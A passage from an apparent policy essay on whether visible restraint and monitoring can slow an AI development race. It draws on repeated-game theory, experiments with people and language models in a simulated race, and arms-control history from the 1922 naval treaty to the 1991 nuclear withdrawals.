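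But secrecy helps only if cheating comes to light in some other way. A firm that cheats in an auction exposes itself by winning, whereas a developer that secretly trains a model may go undetected for months. The argument therefore supports hiding exact capabilities and plans, but not whether a developer has kept to the agreement. Secrecy also helps less when a single sprint can decide the race, because the threat of ending future cooperation is then a weak deterrent.

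An intermediary can choose how much each side learns. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study firms that learn about demand or costs from an algorithm. Collusion is most profitable when the algorithm conceals the exact state of the market whenever it is above some level. This result concerns prices, but a monitor serving two laboratories might similarly confirm that both were complying without revealing when either would benefit most from cheating.

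### When faster reports do harm

The timing of information matters as well as its detail. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) compare the effects of lower interest rates, more frequent decisions and faster reporting. The three changes have equivalent effects if the partners observe each other perfectly. When observation is imperfect, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but more frequent decisions and faster reporting make it harder if the rate is low.

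For example, suppose A and B have both paused, and an unreliable monitor checks B every month. Each check produces a warning 10 percent of the time if B is complying and 30 percent of the time if B is racing. If A resumes racing after a single warning, there is a 72 percent chance that a false alarm will end the pause within a year even though B is complying. If A instead waits for a yearly report and responds only to four or more warnings, that chance drops to 2.6 percent. A would then detect a rival that races all year only about half the time, compared with 99 percent under the monthly rule, but a severe enough punishment can offset some of the difference.

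A could receive monthly reports and still wait until the end of the year before acting, but B might see the reports too. After eleven months without a warning, B would know that it could race in the twelfth without risking punishment, because one warning could not bring the total to four. If the monitor releases nothing until the year is over, B never learns when it is safe to cheat.

Delay helps here only because the evidence is ambiguous. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described at the start, where news is always true, delay helps only the cheater. The result also requires patient players, and a substantial hazard makes players behave as if they were impatient. It also doesn't account for a rival that gains a decisive lead during the year. The result therefore favours patience when AI developers see doubtful signs, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use, but not when they have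 proof of a secret training run.

### The case for openness

The usual view is that information helps cartels. Awaya and Krishna (2020) note in *Information exchange in cartels* that antitrust authorities object to firms exchanging data on costs, prices or sales because it lets competitors watch each other closely and so collude. Sugaya and Wolitzky identify exceptions. Their argument and that of Abreu and colleagues both still depend on some way of punishing cheats.

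Secrecy about weapons can also cause the conflict that the weapons are meant to prevent. In the models in Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), two states arm, then bargain, and fight if they fail to agree. Neither has any secrets at the start, but each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Roughly, if a state could count on a settlement based on the forces its rival expected it to have, it could save money by secretly building less. Its rival would then have reason to doubt those forces and might fight rather than settle. Meirowitz and Sartori use this to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

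According to Coe and Vaynman, Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that states often stay silent about their strength because an opponent who knew it could prepare against it. Inability to prove strength is not the main obstacle to disclosure. Lindsey gives examples of leaders who revealed their capabilities credibly and without much sacrifice. In 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations.

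Openness about whether a rival is arming has the strongest support. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) find that peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. When they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with the result. The rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up. Coe and Vaynman accept this argument but add that a state will allow inspection only if it can trust the inspecting side not to exploit what it learns.

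Whether both sides see the same evidence may also matter. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), a survey of models of conflict, concludes that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. A developer that knows its rival has received a false alarm can explain the alarm, or at least understand why the rival has sped up. If only the rival has seen the alarm, its acceleration looks like aggression, and the developer may respond by racing too.

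## Experiments with people and language models

The formal models describe players who calculate perfectly and mostly expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments can test whether people respond to a rival's restraint as these models assume. Two experiments from 2026 simulate an AI race directly, but neither varies what the players can see. Older experiments vary this in simpler games unrelated to AI.

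### Racing against another person

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

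The company that got further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. In each round, the players also divided four points in proportion to their speed, and a player who chose Safe lost one point. Each player therefore earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

Unsafe moves carried a risk that applied only at the end of the race. The winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

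After each round, all participants saw their rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. Because only the maximum risk differed between groups, the experiment can't show whether hiding some of this information would have made people more or less careful, but it does show which parts they responded to.

The rival's last move mattered most. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This is roughly the conditional restraint that the repeated-game models rely on. The figure may overstate the effect, though, because two reckless players will seem to be copying each other even if neither pays attention to the other. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

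The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, but this result was significant only when the analysis also controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. The results give only limited support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a follower will gamble.

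Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a large but uncertain one, as a measure of their attitude to risk. This choice did not detectably predict how often they chose Unsafe. The maximum risk in the race had only a modest effect. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

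The rules of the race may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent changed nothing. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A single Unsafe move turns the tie into a win and raises expected earnings to 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 percent, and to 99 points if it is 90 percent. This makes the race as decisive as the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

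In the experiment, unlike in their model, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so one player's recklessness never endangered the other. The experiment therefore does not test the claim that a shared danger can make restraint the best response to restraint.

### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with the sequences from the 340 people. They also measured which facts about the race best predicted a player's next move. The percentages in the last column are shares of total predictive weight.

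| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk (see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

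Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. It played against a copy of itself, and the copy's last move appeared to predict the model's next one only because both were reacting to the same level of risk.

People varied far more than any of the language models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, as a player afraid of falling behind might. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 percent of the time when leading and 87 percent when last.

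These language models also saw the full state of the race in every condition, so this experiment doesn't test observability either. It suggests that a rival's visible restraint would affect the choices of some language models and hardly affect those of others, but the wording of the instructions could easily outweigh this difference. Telling a model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points.

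It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but could work out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Five of the seven models in the main comparison were also small, fast versions rather than their makers' most capable ones.

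### Changing what players can see

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) varied only what players learned about their partner's actions. At New York University, 206 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last. Some saw exactly what their partner had done, while others saw a signal that was wrong one time in ten. With these noisy signals, players under public monitoring saw both players' signals, while players under private monitoring saw only the signal about their partner.

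In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber switched some of the moves themselves, so that their 384 participants at Harvard sometimes defected after choosing to cooperate, or cooperated after choosing to defect. Partners saw the move but not the intention behind it. In the games shown in the table below, a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained 8. Both sets of figures come from the last four games each participant played, after some practice.

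| Experiment | What players saw | Participants | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues | True moves | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| | Public signals, 10% wrong | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| | Private signals, 10% wrong | 72 | 61% | 46% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Moves without errors | 48 | 83% | 78% |
| | Moves with 1 in 16 errors | 58 | 87% | 82% |
| | Moves with 1 in 8 errors | 90 | 76% | 59% |

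Perfect information did not produce the most cooperation in either experiment. In the first, people cooperated significantly more over all rounds with noisy public signals than with true ones. In the second, a few errors made no significant difference, but doubling the number of errors reduced cooperation sharply.

People kept cooperating because they gave each other the benefit of the doubt. After cooperating with a partner who appeared to defect, participants cooperated again 41 percent of the time if the information was certain, 55 percent if it was noisy and public, and 47 percent if it was noisy and private. In the Harvard experiment, 66 to 77 percent of people overlooked a first defection when partners sometimes defected by accident, compared with 42 percent when every move was deliberate. Many of those who overlooked it later said they had assumed it was a mistake.

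This leniency agrees with the theory of Abreu and colleagues, in which players with unreliable evidence do better by waiting for more. If both players in the public-signal games had responded to the first bad signal by defecting forever, they would have kept only about 37 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

People cooperated as much with private signals as with perfect information, although theory would suggest that private signals make cooperation harder. To cooperate in equilibrium when neither side knows what the other has seen, players need intricate strategies that mix cooperation and defection at random. Cooperation was higher with public signals than with private ones, which fits the idea that shared misperceptions are less harmful than private ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first round.

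The payoffs mattered at least as much as the information. Fudenberg and colleagues kept the error rate at 1 in 8 and varied how much cooperation benefited the partner:

| Benefit to partner ÷ cost to self | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 2.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 59% |

At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it was both the most common and the most profitable strategy. People still cooperated about a third of the time, which a model of calculating players can't explain. At the higher ratios, strategies that began by cooperating earned more than the others. So seeing a rival cooperate encouraged cooperation mainly where the payoffs could sustain it, as in the models.

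Noise looks worse in other experiments. Aoyagi and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which cooperation fell steadily as the signals became less reliable. The Harvard results have held up better than many laboratory findings. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and no failed ones.

Neither experiment delayed the news, so they provide little evidence about the detection lags on which Fudenberg and Koh's results depend. Under the rule for repeated play given at the start, the New York game's payoffs could sustain cooperation even if a cheater went undetected for twelve rounds, longer than the average game of about ten. Better information can help little when cooperation is that easy to sustain. It might matter much more in a race with a large reward for cheating.

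### Seeing how much a rival gains

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, ran a market experiment in which they told some firms what each rival had done and how much profit it had made, and gave other firms only averages. The firms with more detailed information competed harder, which is good for customers but means the firms showed less mutual restraint. An earlier version of the paper reports a significant effect in markets where firms choose how much to produce.

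Imitation is one possible reason. Suppose four firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 12.5 units, the price is 50 and each earns 625, the most they can earn together. If one firm raises its output to 20, it earns 850 and the others earn 531 each. A firm that sees these profits may copy the most successful rival. But if all four produce 20 units, the price drops to 20 and each earns only 400. A firm that sees only averages can't tell which rival to copy.

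The same could happen between AI developers. If companies saw that a rival had gained customers after shortening its safety tests, they might shorten theirs too, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. Like Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory of cartels, the market experiment counts against the assumption that more information about rivals always helps firms hold back. It doesn't show that firms should hide whether they are complying with an agreement, because its detailed treatment revealed actions and profits together.

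### Announcing a concession

In the experiments described so far, players could show restraint only through their moves. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state could reduce tension by announcing a small concession, carrying it out whatever the other side did, and inviting a response. If the other side exploited the concession, the state would retaliate only mildly. This strategy is called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction).

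*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested GRIT in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The 32 groups and 32 individuals each played against one of four programmed strategies, including GRIT, a strategy that used announcements to deceive, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Comparing these strategies helps separate the effect of an honest announcement from that of simple reciprocity. However, each strategy faced only about eight groups and eight individuals, too few to measure small differences reliably.

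Another test of GRIT, with 96 people, addressed the danger of exploitation more directly. A simulated partner cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either did the same or announced and followed a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Some participants chose their move after seeing the partner's, so they could exploit its cooperation without risk in that round. The experimenters predicted that the conciliatory strategy would bring more cooperation even from these participants, and the results supported this prediction.

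In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the start, B always exploits A's visible restraint. The GRIT result is consistent with this, because participants faced the same partner for many rounds and had reason to keep it cooperating. The experiment is closer to the repeated game, except that words also made the partner's intentions easier to read. Because the partner was programmed and had nothing to lose, the experiment shows how people respond to a concession, but not whether a real competitor would be willing to make one.

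### From small stakes to companies and states

Participants in these experiments played for small sums. They earned $33 on average in New York and $22 at Harvard, and the prize in the AI race was £2. The usual objection is that young volunteers playing for so little can't stand in for experienced executives, let alone governments. This is a serious problem for the absolute rates, so a cooperation rate of 58 percent is no reason to expect AI developers to pause 58 percent of the time.

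Comparisons between groups generalize somewhat better. Participants in each monitoring condition came from the same population and played for the same stakes, so differences between conditions probably reflect the information players had. If students forgive more when evidence is doubtful, executives may too, although someone who fears losing a company or a war might be much less forgiving of a false alarm. Higher stakes could also make people more forgiving if they include a disaster that would harm both players, which none of these games did.

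Companies and states also decide as groups. Other experiments have found that groups compete more fiercely than individuals in games like these, but the difference shrinks when the players take turns. Two organizations may therefore reciprocate restraint less readily than individual volunteers do, particularly if both have to act at once.

Participants in New York also gained practice by playing between 9 and 22 games with changing partners, and they saw the complete record after each one. In the first game, they were 23 to 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. By the last game, the difference had grown to 51 to 59 points. People had to learn to reward restraint and punish its absence. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, may get only one race, and their early responses to each other could resemble those of the beginners.

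## Arms restraint that rivals could see, 1922 to 1991

Governments have faced choices like those in the experiments with their own security at stake. Six well-documented cases between 1922 and 1991 differ in what a state gave up, how quickly it could have resumed, and how well its rival could verify the restraint. Rivals' responses also varied, with one matching a concession within eight days and another signing a treaty and secretly breaking it for almost twenty years. In every case, the rival had other reasons for its response, which may explain it better than the restraint does.

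### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) names money as the main motive for limits. The United States was in recession, and voters had turned against President Wilson's plan to overtake the British fleet with more than 50 new ships. Japan had chronic economic problems. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military advantage in accepting limits, because the Americans would then have to shrink their fleet as well.

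The United States proposed that it, Britain and Japan immediately stop building battleships and battlecruisers. A history from Kansas State University puts the proposed fleets at about half the size that the US Navy's planning board had originally wanted. The board protested, without success. The treaty of 6 February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Countries had six months to make most surplus ships unfit for war and eighteen to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a new battleship for ten years. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons.

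Cheating on the battleship limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 would have been slow and easy to see. A new battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, and each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel. A power also had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty. But rivals found it harder to check the size of ships than their number, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers later exceeded the treaty's size limit.

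The three main naval powers kept to the battleship limits until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Because they had stopped together, none of them had to stop first and wait for the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's simultaneous stopping. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936. American and British leaders had about two years' warning that the limits would end, but they were slow to use it. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that they were not alarmed because they were convinced they would win any new race.

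The race had meanwhile moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the dispute grew so heated that the negotiators dropped any limit on cruiser numbers. They capped only size, at 10,000 tons, and gun calibre, at 8 inches, and navies soon adopted these limits as their standard design. The Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925) reported that Japan admitted to building 21 cruisers and destroyers and 14 submarines, while defending itself against the charge that it was forcing a new naval race.

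A conference in Geneva in the summer of 1927 failed to stop this. Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* describes how the Americans wanted parity with Britain in every class of warship. The delegates could not agree on how to divide the smaller ships, and it took a treaty signed in London in 1930 to limit those. The United States, which had planned 23 heavy cruisers, accepted 15 with an option on three more, and Japan stayed at 12.

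The race in heavy cruisers was smaller than the one it replaced. The London treaty allowed the three main powers a combined total of about 435,000 tons of heavy cruisers, roughly a quarter of the tonnage scrapped after 1922. But the limits also changed what navies learned to build. Somogyi and Blanton point out that the powers had nearly filled their battleship quotas but had used little of their aircraft carrier quotas. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into carriers, the type of ship that later dominated the Pacific war.

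### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests, but the United States and Britain did not follow. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting when talks on a permanent ban opened. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, before the talks began. The last American test was on 30 October and the last Soviet one on 3 November. Eisenhower was partly concerned with appearances. At a meeting in May 1954, quoted by the National Security Archive, he had said that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot".

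A large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was impossible to hide, but a small one underground could pass for an earthquake. In March 1958 the US government's Ad Hoc Working Group, which studied whether a test halt was feasible, sent the White House a report with an appendix on concealing underground tests. Preparations were even harder to detect, so each side could learn of the other's test within hours, but not in advance.

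The halt lasted 34 months. On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. Moscow announced this on 30 August. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement records that American intelligence knew of it beforehand, but only early enough for officials to start drafting a reply. The tests began on 1 September, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 in about two months, including one of 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion in history. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes President Kennedy's complaint that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

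The United States detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately and tested underground on 15 September 1961, but it did not start its own series in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. A state that keeps its test site and crews ready can respond sooner, but it also looks more like it is about to cheat.

Of the six cases, this one most clearly shows a state using its rival's restraint to gain ground, but the Soviet decision also had other causes. The Berlin crisis was at its height, and East Germany had begun building the Wall on 13 August. France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had been testing since February 1960. The United States was ahead in warhead design and, despite talk of a "missile gap", in missiles too, so a halt kept the Soviet Union behind. Washington was also hedging. The State Department's *August 1961* lists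 a presidential approval, dated 7 August, to raise the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, and a request the next day for a standby plan to resume testing.

The episode made it harder to win support for later restraint. By October, Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed any return to an "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the State Department's *October 1961*.

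### Osgood's proposal and Kennedy's halt in 1963

Charles Osgood designed GRIT, a strategy of announced concessions that psychologists later tested in the laboratory, for the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports a talk in which he told students that the great powers were accumulating weapons because each responded to the other's moves. He thought the same habit could also lead them to reduce their weapons.

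Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the rules Osgood set out in a 1962 book. A state should announce each concession publicly before carrying it out, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite some kind of reply. It should vary its concessions unpredictably, so that some concern trade or science instead of weapons. It has to be sincere, because both allies and enemies will notice if it isn't. It should keep making concessions for a considerable time whether or not it gets an answer, which makes GRIT more patient than tit-for-tat, but it should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. These last two rules are compatible if the unanswered concessions stay small.

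On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to Russia Matters, the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, printed the full text in its main newspapers and paused its own tests without announcing it. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech. By 20 June the two governments had agreed on an emergency hotline, and on 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

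The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and read it as a test of Osgood's theory. American concessions were mostly small, and the Soviet Union quickly answered with concessions of similar size. The exchange slowed in the autumn, when the US government lost interest. Etzioni thought the experiment ended because it worked better than its sponsors wanted. West Germany was protesting, an election year was coming, and public hopes were running too high. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer steps of its own, which the United States had to answer or else damage the goodwill.

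The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, argues that Etzioni missed the steps that followed. Under President Johnson, the two sides also made matching cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and front-line troops in Central Europe, which mattered more than ending radio jamming.

As an experiment, however, 1963 had serious flaws. It isn't clear that anyone was applying GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Clinton St. Quarterly reports that his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of the strategy until many years later and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Osgood's rules also required the speech to be a surprise, but Kennedy's team had consulted Moscow informally beforehand. American University's *Norman Cousins* credits Cousins, a magazine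 editor, with carrying messages between the two leaders.

The main objection is that both sides already wanted to ease tensions. The missile crisis had frightened them, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Both had finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, so neither gave up much by pausing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a test ban in the same speech, so the two governments had agreed to hold them before he offered his halt. Horowitz made a wider criticism in the 1960s in *Unilateral Initiatives*. He argued that advocates of such concessions treated the Cold War as a matter of wills when it was a matter of national interests, and assumed without evidence that the Soviet Union was willing and able to follow.

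But wanting a ban had not been enough to produce one. Talks had dragged on since 1958, and *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace* describes trust in early June as so low that each side was sure the other would break any treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Khrushchev later told an American envoy that Kennedy's speech was the greatest by a president since Roosevelt. The speech probably explains when the Soviets responded better than it explains why they were willing to. Influencing the timing is still useful, because in an assurance game two willing sides may lack only a visible first move.

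The treaty did not ban underground tests, so testing moved underground. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty ended most fallout from the two superpowers' tests, which was one of its aims, but it hardly slowed the design of new weapons. It may have been possible only because it allowed underground tests. Banning them would have required inspectors on Soviet soil, and the two sides could not agree on how many.

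### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and the army had destroyed its stocks by early 1973. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union, which had earlier insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, signed a convention in 1972 that banned biological weapons alone and did not provide for inspections.

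Almost immediately the Soviet government expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built up an organization called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, about sixteen years after the expansion began. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

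The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and leading Soviet biologists were promising their government new ones from genetic engineering. The programme may well have expanded in the 1970s whatever Nixon did, so the expansion may not have been the extreme exploitation of his restraint that it appears to be. It is still the most discouraging of the six cases for anyone who hopes that a public example will spread. Many of those involved also believed that the American programme had only gone into hiding, a belief that an American disinformation operation may have encouraged. Nixon's restraint was real and public, but Moscow had no good way to observe it, because closing a weapons laboratory looks much the same from outside as moving it.

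The United States lost little by its restraint. Nixon's advisers had concluded that germs were unreliable weapons and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons to deter an attack. If germ weapons had been decisive, sixteen years of undetected Soviet work on them could have been fatal. American restraint lasted even though the Soviets exploited it, because it had never depended on their doing the same.

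### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The moratorium was due to last until the end of the year, but he extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after the first American test of 1987, on 3 February, and Soviet testing resumed on 26 February after a pause of almost 19 months.

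The United States could largely verify that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing, because seismometers outside the country would have picked up all but small explosions. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences also let a private American group set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan. Verification was one of the Reagan administration's stated objections to joining the halt, but the administration would probably have refused even without it. Officials also said that the United States had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. They noted that the Soviet Union had stopped just after a busy period of testing, and they remembered that it had resumed testing in 1961 after an earlier moratorium. The administration also wanted tests to develop new warheads and for its missile defence research, which included a laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

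The United States kept testing at about the same rate as before, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would, but it did not exploit the halt in any obvious way. *Pause from Behind* argues that a laggard who stops first may persuade the leader to stop too. In this case the side with the weaker economy and technology stopped publicly, and the United States saw no reason to follow.

Gorbachev's restraint had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also refrained from larger ones, though it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so it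 is difficult to credit the 1985 moratorium with more than a small part in ending the tests.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992, and by May all Soviet short-range warheads were back in Russia.

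Neither side inspected the other. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 ranged from about 13,000 to 22,000, so nobody abroad knew how many remained. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the reductions it promised. Still, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service faster than their diplomats usually drafted a treaty. The earlier treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years.

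Both sides moved quickly because of circumstances that no strategy can reproduce. In August a group of Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the country was breaking up. Both governments feared that warheads scattered across the republics would fall into the wrong hands. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose, because Germany had reunited and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved. Each side would have wanted most of these withdrawals even if the other had kept its weapons. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev an occasion to act and political cover for doing so.

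| Restraint | What the rival could see | Time needed to resume | The rival's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Ships and shipyards, but not exact tonnage | About three years per ship | Kept the limits until 1936, but built more cruisers |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Large tests, but not preparations | Weeks underground, months in the atmosphere | 34 months of restraint, then more than 50 tests |
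| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nearly all such tests | Months | Matching halt, and a treaty in 45 days |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Very little | Probably a few years | Signed a ban and secretly expanded |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | All but small tests | Weeks | More than 20 tests, then a joint experiment |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Some withdrawals, but not stocks | Weeks to redeploy, years to rebuild | Similar measures within eight days |

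### How often the superpowers replied in kind

Famous concessions may be unusual, so researchers have also used statistics to study thousands of ordinary acts. They take news reports of what one government said or did to another, score each event on a scale from hostile to cooperative, and add up the scores by week, month or year. One collection of these events, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, covers 1948 to 1978.

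Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, used three collections to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about forty years. The three countries have six one-way relationships, such as Soviet behaviour toward China, and vector autoregression predicts each one from the recent past of all six. If American cooperation helps predict Soviet cooperation soon afterwards, even after accounting for past Soviet behaviour, the Soviet Union is reciprocating.

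*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991) found reciprocity between each pair of countries, along with a strong tendency for each country to keep doing what it had been doing. The article calls the result a relatively stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) notes that, in this research, none of the three countries followed an inverse strategy, in which hostility from a rival makes a state more cooperative. If that finding is reliable, it counts against the idea that states usually have to bully a rival into restraint.

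Other results give less support to Osgood. According to a table in the review by Crescenzi and colleagues, four studies of these countries before Goldstein and Freeman's had found reciprocity as a general norm, five had found it only among some of the countries, and four, all on arms spending, had found none. Governments may well return polite speeches without changing how many missiles they build. In a 1990 study, Rajmaira and Ward compared short and long periods and found little immediate reciprocity. In their results, each country mostly followed its own past behaviour, and relations drifted back to a normal level after each shock.

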